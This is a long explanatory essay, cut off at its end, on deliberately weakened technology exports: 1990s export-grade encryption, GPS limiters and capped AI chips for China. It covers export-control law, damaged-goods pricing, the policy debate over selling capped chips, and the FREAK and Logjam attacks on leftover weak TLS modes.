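# Deliberately Degraded Technology Exports and Their Lessons for Performance-Capped AI Chips

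## What a deliberately degraded export is

A degraded export is a product that its maker has deliberately weakened, compared with the home version, so that it can be sold abroad. In the 1990s, American software firms shipped foreign customers encryption with short keys. The Soviet Union sold Egypt, Iraq and Syria weapons that lacked some of the equipment its own forces had. After the United States restricted exports of its best AI chips in 2022, the American chip designer Nvidia made weaker ones for China. All of these sales rely on the assumption that a seller can provide the useful part of a product while withholding the dangerous part.

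When a government refuses a sale, the buyer gets nothing from that seller and has to smuggle the product, copy it or do without. The buyer of a degraded export gets a working product, so the effect depends on how much the missing capability was worth and whether the buyer can restore it or make up for it.

Selling an older product is different again, because nobody has weakened it. It is the full domestic version of an earlier generation, and it looks weak only beside its successor. Nvidia's H200 is the current example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), it was the company's second-best chip when President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy it. With a capped chip, by contrast, the maker has cut performance to bring it below a limit in the export rules. The chip may match the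 newest model in everything except the quantity the rules measure.

### The forms it takes

- A shorter key: export-grade encryption, the kind that met American export rules in the 1990s, typically had 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys.
- A blurred signal: American GPS satellites sent civilian receivers a deliberately inexact signal, called Selective Availability, until 2 May 2000 (at 04:05 UTC, according to NavCom's *NCT-2030M User Guide*).
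- A slower processor: Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has fewer processor cores than the H100 from which it derives.
- A software limiter: GPS receivers from the American maker Trimble stop giving positions above 600 metres a second or 18,000 metres of altitude.
- A weapon stripped of its best parts: in March 2025 Trump said that the United States might sell certain allies its coming F-47 fighter in a version toned down by "about 10%", as Forces News reported.

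Some of these fit the definition better than others. Selective Availability blurred the signal for American civilians too, so it separated the military from everyone else rather than Americans from foreigners. It belongs here because it had the same purpose, to let foreigners navigate without the accuracy a weapon needs. Soviet export tanks are a less clear case. Western writers nicknamed them "monkey models", but the reference entry *T-72M* describes export versions of the T-72 as often a generation behind and missing some sophisticated modules, though not very different in performance apart from the earliest. They were partly stripped down and partly just old, and the nickname probably exaggerates the stripping.

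The GPS receiver is the clearest example. In *Export laws don't just affect crypto*, a post to a mailing list of privacy activists, Green (1996) quoted the small print of one receiver's specification sheet. The receiver worked up to 60,000 feet and 1,000 nautical miles an hour. Options up to 25,000 nautical miles an hour were "available in the U.S.", so whether a buyer could get the faster version depended on location.

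### Licences, thresholds and CoCom

Export control law requires sellers to ask permission before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of most weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS regulates both AI chips and ordinary GPS receivers.

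Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). Exporters check the technical characteristics against the Commerce Control List, where many entries contain a number. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) gives the example of satellite navigation receivers for aircraft, which the list covers if they can provide navigation information at speeds above 600 metres a second. Such a number is an export threshold, above which the product needs a government licence.

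If the item is above the threshold, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have the right to review the application (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). BIS may then judge it case by case or start from a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice. An item below the threshold does not need a licence on technical grounds, but may still need one if the buyer is blacklisted or the intended use is forbidden.

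A performance threshold encourages sellers to design products that fall just below it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD responded to the chip controls by calibrating processors for China to fall just below the limits while still supporting AI development. The government only published the limits, and the companies weakened the chips themselves, with a commercial incentive to weaken them as little as possible. Under Selective Availability, by contrast, the state owned the GPS satellites and controlled the degradation directly. Who controls the degradation matters a good deal when judging whether a degraded export served its purpose.

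Old limits can also persist in sellers' notices. None of the rules that Kim quotes contains an altitude figure, but Trimble's *Legal information* (2026), a notice to buyers, still gives a cut-off of 18,000 metres and attributes both limits to the Commerce Department. The figure is within a few hundred metres of the 60,000 feet on Green's specification sheet, so it is probably left over from an earlier rule. The notice also calls the cut-off a "COCOM situation", after a committee that dissolved in 1994.

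That committee was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its main European allies set it up in 1949 to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They needed it because of foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get an equivalent product from a seller the controls do not cover. If a French firm will sell what an American firm may not, the American firm loses the sale and the buyer still gets the product. Since 1969, US law has directed the government to take foreign availability into account.

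CoCom was not based on a treaty. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* counts 17 member states, of which only the United States controlled re-exports. CoCom's early lists even included typewriters. Its best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computerised controls for machine tools, and Soviet submarines became quieter. The Norwegian trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry had registered the machines as older models that the CoCom lists did not cover. When a rule exempts less capable products, exporters have a reason to describe better products as less capable.

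Galeev and Sastry nevertheless conclude that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked, though their own material makes that hard to judge. They describe Soviet ministries and spy agencies bidding against each other for the same smuggled IBM computer, so Soviet planning caused some of the country's lag in computing. Every later case is hard to judge for the same reason, since a buyer who falls behind might have done so without the controls. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser, and its members cannot block one another's sales.

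Border controls have meanwhile become less effective, because a customer can rent time on a chip in another country's data centre without importing it. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to limit such remote access, as reported in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

### Aims, and three tests

Selling a weakened product looks like a way to serve two competing aims of American law. In the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), Congress allows controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. Congress also wants the United States to keep its technological leadership, which it says requires American firms to be competitive in global markets.

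Within that compromise a government may be after quite different things:

- It may want to deny a capability outright, as with a receiver that goes dead at missile speeds.
- It may want to go on eavesdropping, which calls for a key short enough for its own codebreakers and long enough to satisfy the customer.
- It may want time. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, called in September 2022 for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.
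- It may want to keep sales and influence. Some participants in the American chip debate argue that selling to Chinese firms keeps them reliant on US suppliers, while others answer that the sales fill gaps China cannot yet fill itself.
- It may not trust the buyer to remain a friend. Trump's reason for the weaker F-47 was that "someday, maybe they're not our allies".

Three tests apply to each case. Did the weakening meet its security aim? Did anyone circumvent the limit? Did it do lasting harm?

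The answers to these questions can differ. A buyer may take two years to get around a limit, which is a success if the government wanted delay and a failure if it wanted to keep the capability from the buyer altogether. A limit may also hold but achieve nothing because the buyer can do the dangerous work without exceeding it. Lasting harm means damage that outlives the rule or affects people the rule never concerned, as when the FREAK and Logjam attacks of 2015 exploited leftover export-grade keys to target ordinary web users. A lost market, or a foreign rival that the restriction helped to create, would also count, though such harm is harder to attribute to a rule. China, for example, adopted a policy of building its own chip industry in 2014, years before the controls on AI chips.

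### What a key length means

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. An attacker with no better method has to try the possible keys one by one. A 40-bit key is made of forty bits, each a 0 or a 1, so it has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many.

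Suppose an attacker can test a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 37 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through the search. An attacker with a thousand such machines needs a thousandth of the time, so a short key gets weaker as computers become faster and cheaper. The exporting government may have chosen 40 bits with its own codebreakers in mind, but a criminal with the same computing power can find the key just as quickly.

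A key's advertised length can overstate its strength. If a product has a 64-bit key but always sets ten of the bits to zero, an attacker has only 2⁵⁴ keys to try, so its effective key length, the number of bits an attacker must guess, is 54. Lengths also can't be compared directly between secret keys and public keys, which computers use to agree on a secret key. An attacker breaks a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, which takes far less work than trying every value. A 512-bit public key is therefore weak, although a 512-bit secret key would be extremely strong.

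### What an AI chip does

The strength of encryption depends mostly on one number, the key length, whereas an AI chip's performance depends on at least three, and a rule that limits one of them may not limit the others.

The kind of model behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers called weights, which training sets. During training, thousands of chips work together to run batches of text through the model. For each batch, they compare the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, calculate which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and make those changes. When people use the finished model, a stage engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and the chip computes the answer one fragment of a word at a time.

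Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the number of operations a chip can do each second limits how fast it can do the work. The US rules measure this computing speed as total processing performance, which also accounts for the length of the numbers in bits.

A chip rarely reaches that ceiling, because it has to fetch the numbers from memory first. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so. In *Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory with 3.35 terabytes a second for the stacked memory on modern AI chips, more than 130 times as much. Take a simple model of 70 billion weights, one byte each, that has to read all its weights for every fragment of a word. The stacked memory allows about 48 fragments a second for a single reader. With the conventional kind, each fragment takes 2.8 seconds,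 however fast the arithmetic. (Real systems serve many readers on each pass through the weights, so their total output is higher, but the wait for any one reader remains.)

Interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data, matters most in training. In a common arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the text, and then all the chips must combine the changes they have computed before any can continue. Nvidia made the A800 for China by cutting the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, so each exchange takes 50 per cent longer. The effect on the whole run depends on how much of their time the chips spend on exchanges. If they spend a tenth, the run takes only 5 per cent longer, and the slowdown is smaller still if programmers can arrange for fewer exchanges.

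Good links also make it possible to cluster many weaker machines to do the work of a stronger one. CSIS faults the first American chip rule, of 2022, for underestimating this, and calls clustering "radically inefficient, perhaps, but an effective workaround". Clustering takes extra chips, electricity and engineering, so a cap on individual chips may only raise the buyer's costs, by an amount that depends on which of the three quantities the maker cut. The H20 lost much of its computing speed but kept fast memory, so it suits inference better than training.

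### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can rerun the 1990s without export-grade encryption or observe a second China with free access to chips, so the evidence on these questions comes from several incomplete sources. Theoretical arguments can help predict which effects to expect and under what conditions, but seldom how large they will be. Laboratory work on weakened encryption is the most reliable evidence because other researchers can repeat it, but it does not show whether anyone exploited the weakness in practice. Case reports come from real telephone and radio networks, but they overrepresent failures because limits that worked rarely get written up.

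Official reviews drew on licence files and intelligence that outsiders never see, but the reviewers were often judging their own government's policy. The regulatory record gives exact dates and thresholds, which show how quickly sellers redesigned their products but not what buyers did with them. AI developers have reported which chips they trained with, but they have commercial and legal reasons to choose what they disclose. Totals, such as how many chips were smuggled into China or how many its factories can make, are only estimates, and one assumption about factory yields or undetected shipments can change them a great deal.

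## The arguments for and against selling a weakened version

Companies also weaken products for purely commercial reasons. In 1991 Intel released the 486SX, a cheaper version of its 486DX processor with the unit that does fast arithmetic on numbers with decimal points switched off. Hahn, an economist at Keele University, lists it among weakened goods that cost at least as much to produce as the originals. IBM went further with a cheaper laser printer in 1990. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), it ran at half the speed of the original, and the only difference inside was a few extra chips that slowed it down.

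### Why a seller pays to make a product worse

Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, explained the practice as price discrimination, or charging different customers different prices for much the same thing. A seller can't just ask people how much they are willing to pay, but it can offer a worse version that the keenest customers will not want.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Intel has ten engineers and ten home users as customers, and that either chip costs $100 to make. An engineer would pay $600 for a DX and only $300 for an SX. A home user who runs a word processor would pay $250 for either. If Intel sells only the DX, its best price is $600, which loses the home users and makes a profit of $5,000. If it adds the SX at $240 and lowers the DX to $530, the engineers still prefer the DX, the home users buy the SX, and the profit rises to $5,700. Deneckere and McAfee pointed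 out that damaging a product can leave everyone better off, as it does here, where even the engineers save $70 each.

It does not always pay. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when it does. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full version, λ(v) what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable when

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

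falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. In words, the damage must take away a larger share of the value from the keen customers than from the others. In the Intel example the fraction is 1 for home users and 0.4 for engineers. If switching off the arithmetic unit had instead halved the chip's value to everybody, Intel could have charged home users no more than $125. It would then have had to cut the DX to $425 to keep the engineers from trading down, and its profit would have dropped to $3,500.

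If McAfee is right, the missing feature should be one that better-paying customers need and the rest hardly notice. His examples mostly fit. Cheap air fares used to require a Saturday night away, which holidaymakers didn't mind but business travellers hated. Sharp sold an American DVD player that could play European discs but hid the necessary button under the remote control's plastic cover, where enthusiasts soon found it.

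### When a government chooses the damage

An export rule sorts buyers by how dangerous they are, which has little to do with how much they are willing to pay. By McAfee's reasoning, the ideal degraded export would be useless to a missile builder and as good as the original for everyone else. A GPS receiver that stops working at 600 metres a second comes close, because the limit does not affect hikers. Encryption is much harder to degrade in this way, since a foreign bank and a foreign ministry want the same thing from it. AI chips are probably closer to encryption than to GPS. A shopping company and a military contractor both want fast arithmetic, and a cut in speed hurts them in similar proportion. In that case, a seller free to choose would not offer a damaged version.

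Export controls also weaken the seller's incentive to make the degradation hard to reverse. If an engineer found a way to restore an SX, Intel would lose the sale of a DX, so it had a commercial reason to make the damage permanent. A firm that may not sell the full version abroad loses no such sale when a foreign customer restores the missing performance. It may even gain, because the weakened product becomes more attractive. Its only reasons to prevent this are the law and its reputation with regulators.

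The buyer's position also differs. Intel's engineers could get the full chip by paying more, but a foreign buyer above the threshold cannot get it from that seller at any price and so has a reason to look elsewhere. McAfee notes that a competitive market would offer only the undamaged good where damage saves the maker no money. Foreign availability has the same effect on a degraded export. Government-ordered damage should therefore work best where the dangerous use needs something ordinary buyers don't and no foreign firm sells the full version.

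### The case for selling

The plainest reason to sell a weakened version is revenue. A chip costs the same to design however many countries it is sold in, so foreign sales help pay for the next design. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

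Actual sales have been much smaller. Shipments of the H200 to Chinese customers came to less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, and reached $2.4 billion in the following quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Most of what Huang and his critics said in 2026 concerned the H200 rather than capped chips, so their arguments carry over imperfectly. It seems very unlikely that Nvidia's research depended on this money, though smaller firms may be more exposed. If the revenue argument is right, research spending at American suppliers should fall, or grow more slowly, after a foreign market closes, and they should then lose ground at home too.

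Huang himself puts more weight on customers' dependence on American chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) held that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Programmers write software for the chips they have, and moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting it. A customer who has bought American chips for years will therefore tend to keep buying them, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply.

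American officials have acted as though they agreed. President Trump authorised licensed sales of the H20, a capped chip, in August 2025. In December he allowed H200 sales to approved customers, with the United States taking 25 per cent of the proceeds, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). But these decisions are weak evidence of motive. The H200 decision came after a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, and the government may simply have wanted the revenue.

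One objection is that Beijing also influences whether Chinese firms become dependent on American chips. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute, cites Chinese procurement rules that favour domestic technology. It also notes that state media kept warning against relying on American chips after Trump allowed sales of the H20. Nvidia's accounts support this, recording a $0.4 billion charge after Chinese restrictions left the company unable to sell all the H200s it had licences for.

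In AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. China had by then been pursuing self-reliance in chips for years, so that policy evidently did not prevent heavy dependence on a foreign supplier. It is less clear whether a seller can restore that dependence after its government has cut off the supply, as the 2026 sales needed to do.

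Weakening exported chips may also undermine the argument that selling them keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology, because local firms can match a weaker chip more easily. A cap low enough to reassure the Pentagon may therefore lead customers to switch to Chinese suppliers. If weakened chips do maintain dependence, Chinese developers should keep writing software for American chips even where comparable Chinese ones are on sale, and orders should return whenever export licences do.

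Huang made a related argument in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, warning that restrictions would leave Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, with a protected market in which to grow and set standards. He compared this to America's loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks. He calls conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

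Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but people who don't sell chips have reached it as well. James Lewis, in *H200*, a commentary on decades of American export policy, gives a string of cases in which he thinks refusal created competitors:

- After the United States stopped China from launching American-made satellites, the European Union subsidised its own component makers to replace American suppliers. Some foreign firms advertised satellites as free of parts subject to American arms-export rules.
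- Turkey asked to buy American drones, was turned down, and built an industry whose drones many observers prefer to the American ones.
- American software makers were losing ground to foreign firms while encryption controls lasted, and recovered once the government lifted them.

Turkey is the most persuasive of these examples, because it made a specific request and was refused before its industry developed. The encryption example is weaker. American firms came to dominate the internet for many reasons, and Lewis offers no comparison that would isolate the effect of ending the controls. Most of his examples also involve outright refusals to sell, so they support selling something but don't show that a weakened version would have kept the customer.

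Chinese commentators agree with Huang on this point. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who predicted that American pressure would speed the move to domestic chips. This agreement is weak evidence, because a state newspaper would gain from persuading Americans that their controls backfire. Estimates of Chinese chip production would be better evidence if they showed the industry growing faster after a refusal to sell than before it, and slowing when sales resumed.

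### The case against selling

Regulators have to set a threshold on something they can measure, but the buyer may care about something else, such as the fast memory that the H20 kept. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers also improve AI by making their algorithms more efficient. No chip threshold measures those gains, so a buyer can get more out of the same capped chip every year.

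That is true, but the developer with better chips can usually adopt the same efficiencies, so the gap may survive even as both improve. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends several layers of control, including checks on who can use powerful models and who rents computing through the cloud, but it doesn't conclude that Washington should refuse all sales. If a cap's main weakness is that it leaves some qualities unmeasured, capped products should come close to the home version on tasks that depend on those qualities, and buyers will probably shift their work towards those tasks.

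#### Many weak units for one strong one

A buyer can also get around a performance cap by clustering weaker units. Lewis describes buyers doing this under the computer export controls of the 1990s, which set their limit in millions of theoretical operations per second. The cost of clustering depends on how much the seller reduces each unit's performance.

| | Work per day | Price | Cost per unit of work | Number needed to match 1,000 home versions | Total price |
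|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home version | 100 | $100 | $1.00 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Mild cut | 60 | $80 | $1.33 | 1,667 | about $133,000 |
| Deep cut | 20 | $80 | $4.00 | 5,000 | $400,000 |

Suppose the full version of a product costs $100 and does 100 units of work a day. A weakened version that does 60 units for $80 makes the work a third more expensive. A government that badly wants the work done will pay that, and so will many companies. If the weakened version does only 20 units for $80, the work is four times as expensive, at $4 per unit of daily output. The buyer would do better with a local product that does 30 units a day for $100, or $3.33 per unit. So a mild cut delays the buyer very little, and a deep one may send the buyer to a competitor.

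The sum makes the weak units look cheaper than they are. It leaves out buildings, staff, the links between machines, and electricity. If every unit draws the same power, the mild cut needs 1.67 times as much electricity for the same work, and the deep cut needs five times as much. The sum also assumes that 1,667 units working together lose nothing to coordination, which is never quite true, and some work can't be divided among units at all. The seller may not have 5,000 units to deliver, either.

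The comparison also omits a factor that favors the weakened version. If a job barely uses the capped quantity, a unit rated at 60 may do 90 units of real work, which makes it a better buy at $80 than the home version.

Whether clustering defeats a cap therefore depends partly on buyers' budgets. If clustering works, buyers are likely to order more weak units than they ever ordered strong ones, and to build unusually large power supplies to run them. If the cut in performance is too deep to make up this way, orders are likely to fall to almost nothing. Official reviews of the older computer controls contain evidence on clustering.

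Lewis concludes from clustering that controls are futile and that America should capture the market instead. The FDD analysts point out that clustering requires more chips, more power and larger data centres, which is the burden they want controls to impose.

#### Thresholds age

Thresholds also become outdated in two ways. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years. A limit that only the most advanced machines exceed today will, within a few years, cover ordinary ones that foreign firms sell freely. Lewis says the government had to keep revising its 1990s limits for this reason. Meanwhile, a chip held at the limit falls further behind the best one. If it has 60 per cent of the best chip's performance now, it will have 15 per cent in four years. If it still sells for 80 per cent of the best chip's price, the same amount of computing will then cost more than five times as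 much on the capped chip.

The first effect helps the buyer and the second hurts the buyer, so either side can complain that the threshold is out of date. Raising the limit keeps the product saleable but weakens the restriction. If ageing matters as much as the critics think, the regulatory record should show that the limit was revised repeatedly, and that for some time before each revision it either caught harmless goods or no longer constrained anyone.

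#### Refusing the sale

The remaining objection applies even to a cap that works as designed. The buyer gets useful computing from a weakened chip immediately, while any benefit to the seller from the buyer's dependence comes later, if at all. The FDD analysts expect Beijing to "pocket any export control relaxation," with Chinese firms stockpiling American parts, studying them, and continuing to build replacements. On this view, China doesn't have to choose between American chips and self-reliance, because the chips give it time to develop its own.

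Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, took the same side in a policy statement of 27 July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he also has a commercial interest. The position has support from both parties in Congress, though members interpret it differently. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the opening statements of 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, wanted the door "slammed shut" on advanced chips reaching China, but he was talking mainly about smuggling, intermediaries and remote access. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, went further and attacked Nvidia's sales to China in general, accusing Huang of putting profit ahead of national security.

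*Beyond Chips*, a survey by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, describes four bills before Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the most relevant to this argument, would write limits on exports of the most advanced chips into law, so a president could not relax them alone. The others deal with chip tracking, chipmaking equipment and remote access.

Few of these people claim that denial would stop China. The American Action Forum expects controls to slow a rival, and the FDD analysts say much the same. They disagree with Huang largely about timing. If the next few years of AI matter most, a chip delivered today helps a rival more than market share in 2035 helps the seller. Someone who expects a long contest, decided by whose technology the world builds on, will give market share more weight.

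ABC News reports shortages of factory capacity, packaging and memory for AI chips. While these last, making chips for China may also leave fewer for American customers. Huang accepts the principle that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, but he evidently thinks this is compatible with selling to China.

Smuggling alone can't show whether chip controls work. The FDD analysts treat a black market in chips as proof that controls "bite", but supporters of denial could say the same if no chips leaked. The price of smuggled chips might be better evidence, because controls that restrict supply should push it well above the American price. If selling weakened chips helps China now, Chinese developers should train larger models soon after sales resume, while spending on domestic chips continues as before.

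### The cryptographers' objection

Cryptographers in the 1990s also worried that a weakened version would spread beyond its intended buyers, a concern that would have applied even if every foreign buyer had been harmless.

Both ends of an encrypted connection must use the same method, so an American website that wanted foreign visitors had to accept the short keys in their browsers. As a result, American software also included the export-grade mode. In a downgrade attack, an attacker who intercepts the connection may be able to make two up-to-date systems use this mode, although each would have chosen something stronger. Removing the weak mode takes years, because nobody knows which old customers still need it, and the people who maintain the software may have forgotten that it exists.

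Slower chips don't cause this problem, because a slow processor in Shanghai doesn't slow down one in California, and the two don't have to run at a common speed. The objection applies to products that have to work together, and perhaps to any limiter or lock that a maker builds into every chip it sells, at home and abroad. Lewis's separate complaint, that American firms lost customers because of encryption controls, could be wrong without affecting this objection.

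If the cryptographers were right, weak modes should appear in products not made for export and remain there long after the export rule ended. Researchers tested this in 2015 by scanning the web.

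## Experiments on export-grade web encryption

The weak modes that those scans found were about twenty years old. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, invented a protocol called SSL to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. The U.S. State Department licensed exports of most encryption software as munitions until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over. Companies that wanted to sell abroad generally had to shorten their keys, to at most 512 bits for RSA, the public-key method on which SSL mostly relied.

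According to Matthew Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, that ceiling was a compromise, meant to satisfy both business customers and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government. (He is a cryptographer, and not the Green who quoted the GPS specification sheet.)

Because American websites had foreign visitors, the designers of SSL had the browser and the server negotiate which encryption to use. The browser listed the combinations of cryptographic methods it supported, and the server picked one. If both supported strong encryption, they used it, while a browser sold abroad got a weaker export mode. SSL 2 came out in 1995, and SSL 3 replaced it a year later. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, turned SSL into TLS 1.0. Later versions of TLS protect web traffic today.

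The United States relaxed its rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 then dropped the export modes, according to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017). Browser makers stopped offering them, but programmers left the code for them in the software libraries used to build browsers and servers, and many website operators never switched them off. The usual advice was to support every mode so that no visitor would fail to connect, David Adrian said in his 2016 talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. Adrian is a computer scientist who had worked on scans for all three of the flaws described below.

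The export modes had also spread to software that American law did not cover. According to a comment under Green's post, OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries, grew out of code that Eric Young and a few others wrote in Australia. It still included the export modes, presumably because foreign software had to be able to communicate with American software.

### How a browser and a server agree on a key

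Engineers call the opening negotiation the handshake. Once the server has chosen from the browser's list, it sends a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to the site's name. The two sides then agree on a secret key for the rest of the conversation, and each sends the other a check on all the messages so far to reveal any tampering. Because the check depends on the secret key, anyone who can work out the key quickly enough can also forge the check. A weak key therefore undermines the protection against tampering as well as the secrecy.

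With RSA, the server's public key contains the product of two prime numbers. The browser picks a random secret and encrypts it with that key, and only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. Multiplying 53 by 61 is easy, but finding the factors of 3,233 takes some trial and error, and the product in a 512-bit key has about 155 digits.

The other common method, Diffie-Hellman, never sends the secret across the network, even in scrambled form. Both sides use a public prime, say 23, and a public starting number, say 5. The browser secretly picks 7 and sends only the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The server secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. Each side then raises the number it received to its own secret power. Both 10⁷ and 17³ leave a remainder of 14, which is the shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 must find which power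 of 5 leaves a remainder of 17. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it is trivial for 23 but extremely hard when the prime has hundreds of digits.

According to Adrian, the designers weakened each method for export. They limited RSA keys and Diffie-Hellman primes to 512 bits. For the secret key that encrypts the traffic, they had all but five bytes sent in the open, so a 128-bit key had 88 public bits and an effective length of 40 bits.

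### FREAK

Beurdouche and colleagues, at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA, found the first export-key flaw by chance while testing whether TLS software enforces the message order the standard requires. Their tool altered correct handshakes by leaving out a message, repeating one or inserting one from a different mode. Sound software should break off the connection when this happens. Six of the eight libraries they tested had serious flaws.

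One flaw affected OpenSSL, Apple's library and several others. A browser built on one of these libraries would ask for ordinary RSA but accept a 512-bit export key if it received one. Someone controlling the network between browser and server could use this for a downgrade attack. The researchers named the flaw FREAK, for "factoring RSA export keys", and it became public on 3 March 2015. The OpenSSL developers had announced a fix in January, with little publicity.

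Until then, engineers had thought the leftover modes harmless for three reasons, and Green explains why each was wrong. Modern browsers never requested export keys, but the bug made that irrelevant. Engineers believed few servers still offered them, but the scans soon showed otherwise. Breaking a 512-bit key seemed too much work for a single connection. But generating RSA keys takes a lot of computation, so Apache, a common web server program, made one export key at startup and reused it until the server was restarted. Breaking that one key could therefore expose days of traffic. A reader of Green's post tested 368 servers that had the export mode on, and 231 gave the same key on repeated visits.

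Nadia Heninger, then at the University of Pennsylvania, factored several of these keys on computers rented from Amazon. Each took about seven and a half hours and cost $104. In the team's demonstration that followed, a vulnerable browser visited the NSA's website and showed a page that the researchers had altered. The demonstration did not involve the NSA's own machines, because Akamai hosted the site on its content delivery network, which keeps copies of other organisations' websites on servers around the world.

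At the University of Michigan, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that accepted export RSA. They counted HTTPS servers, meaning those that offer web pages over TLS, in three ways:

| Servers counted | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a certificate that browsers trust (about 14 million) | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
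| Those at the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The first row comes to about five million servers. A few companies accounted for most of the steep fall in that row, since Green says content delivery networks ran the vast majority of the exposed machines. The figure for the most popular sites changed far less that week, probably because many separate operators had to act. The scans agree reasonably well. According to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*, a group at Royal Holloway, University of London, ran a scan a week after the announcement and found the weak keys on fewer than 10 per cent of HTTPS servers. The group also counted 664,336 duplicates among the keys, so breaking one key might have exposed many servers.

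A server that accepted export keys exposed only those visitors whose browsers had the bug. To estimate their number, the Michigan team tested the browsers of people who visited its page about FREAK. Of 1.2 million page loads, 223,000, or 18 per cent, came from vulnerable software. Adrian warns that this sample was biased, since worried people were the most likely to visit, some came more than once, and browser makers were already releasing fixes. Firefox did not have the bug, yet 15,600 of the vulnerable visits came from it. The likely cause was programs on the users' computers that intercept web traffic to inspect it, and the team confirmed this for Avast's antivirus software.

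### Logjam

FREAK depended on faulty programs, so repairing them was enough to stop it. A second flaw, public from May 2015, was in the TLS protocol itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, revised from their 2015 paper) describes how it worked. In both ordinary and export Diffie-Hellman, the server chose the prime, signed it and sent it in the same format, but the signature did not cover the name of the mode. A browser that received a 512-bit prime therefore could not tell whether it was an export prime, which the browser had never asked for, or a careless server's ordinary choice. Someone controlling the network could exploit that confusion even when the browser followed the standard.

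The team still had to show that breaking a 512-bit prime was practical during a live connection. Nearly all the work depends on the prime alone, so an attacker needs to do it only once per prime, and each connection that uses that prime then takes little extra effort. Server programs usually came with a ready-made prime so that operators didn't have to generate their own, and two such primes accounted for 92.3 per cent of the exposed sites among the million most popular domains. Apache had shipped the most common one, which accounted for 82 per cent. The other 8 per cent of sites shared 463 primes.

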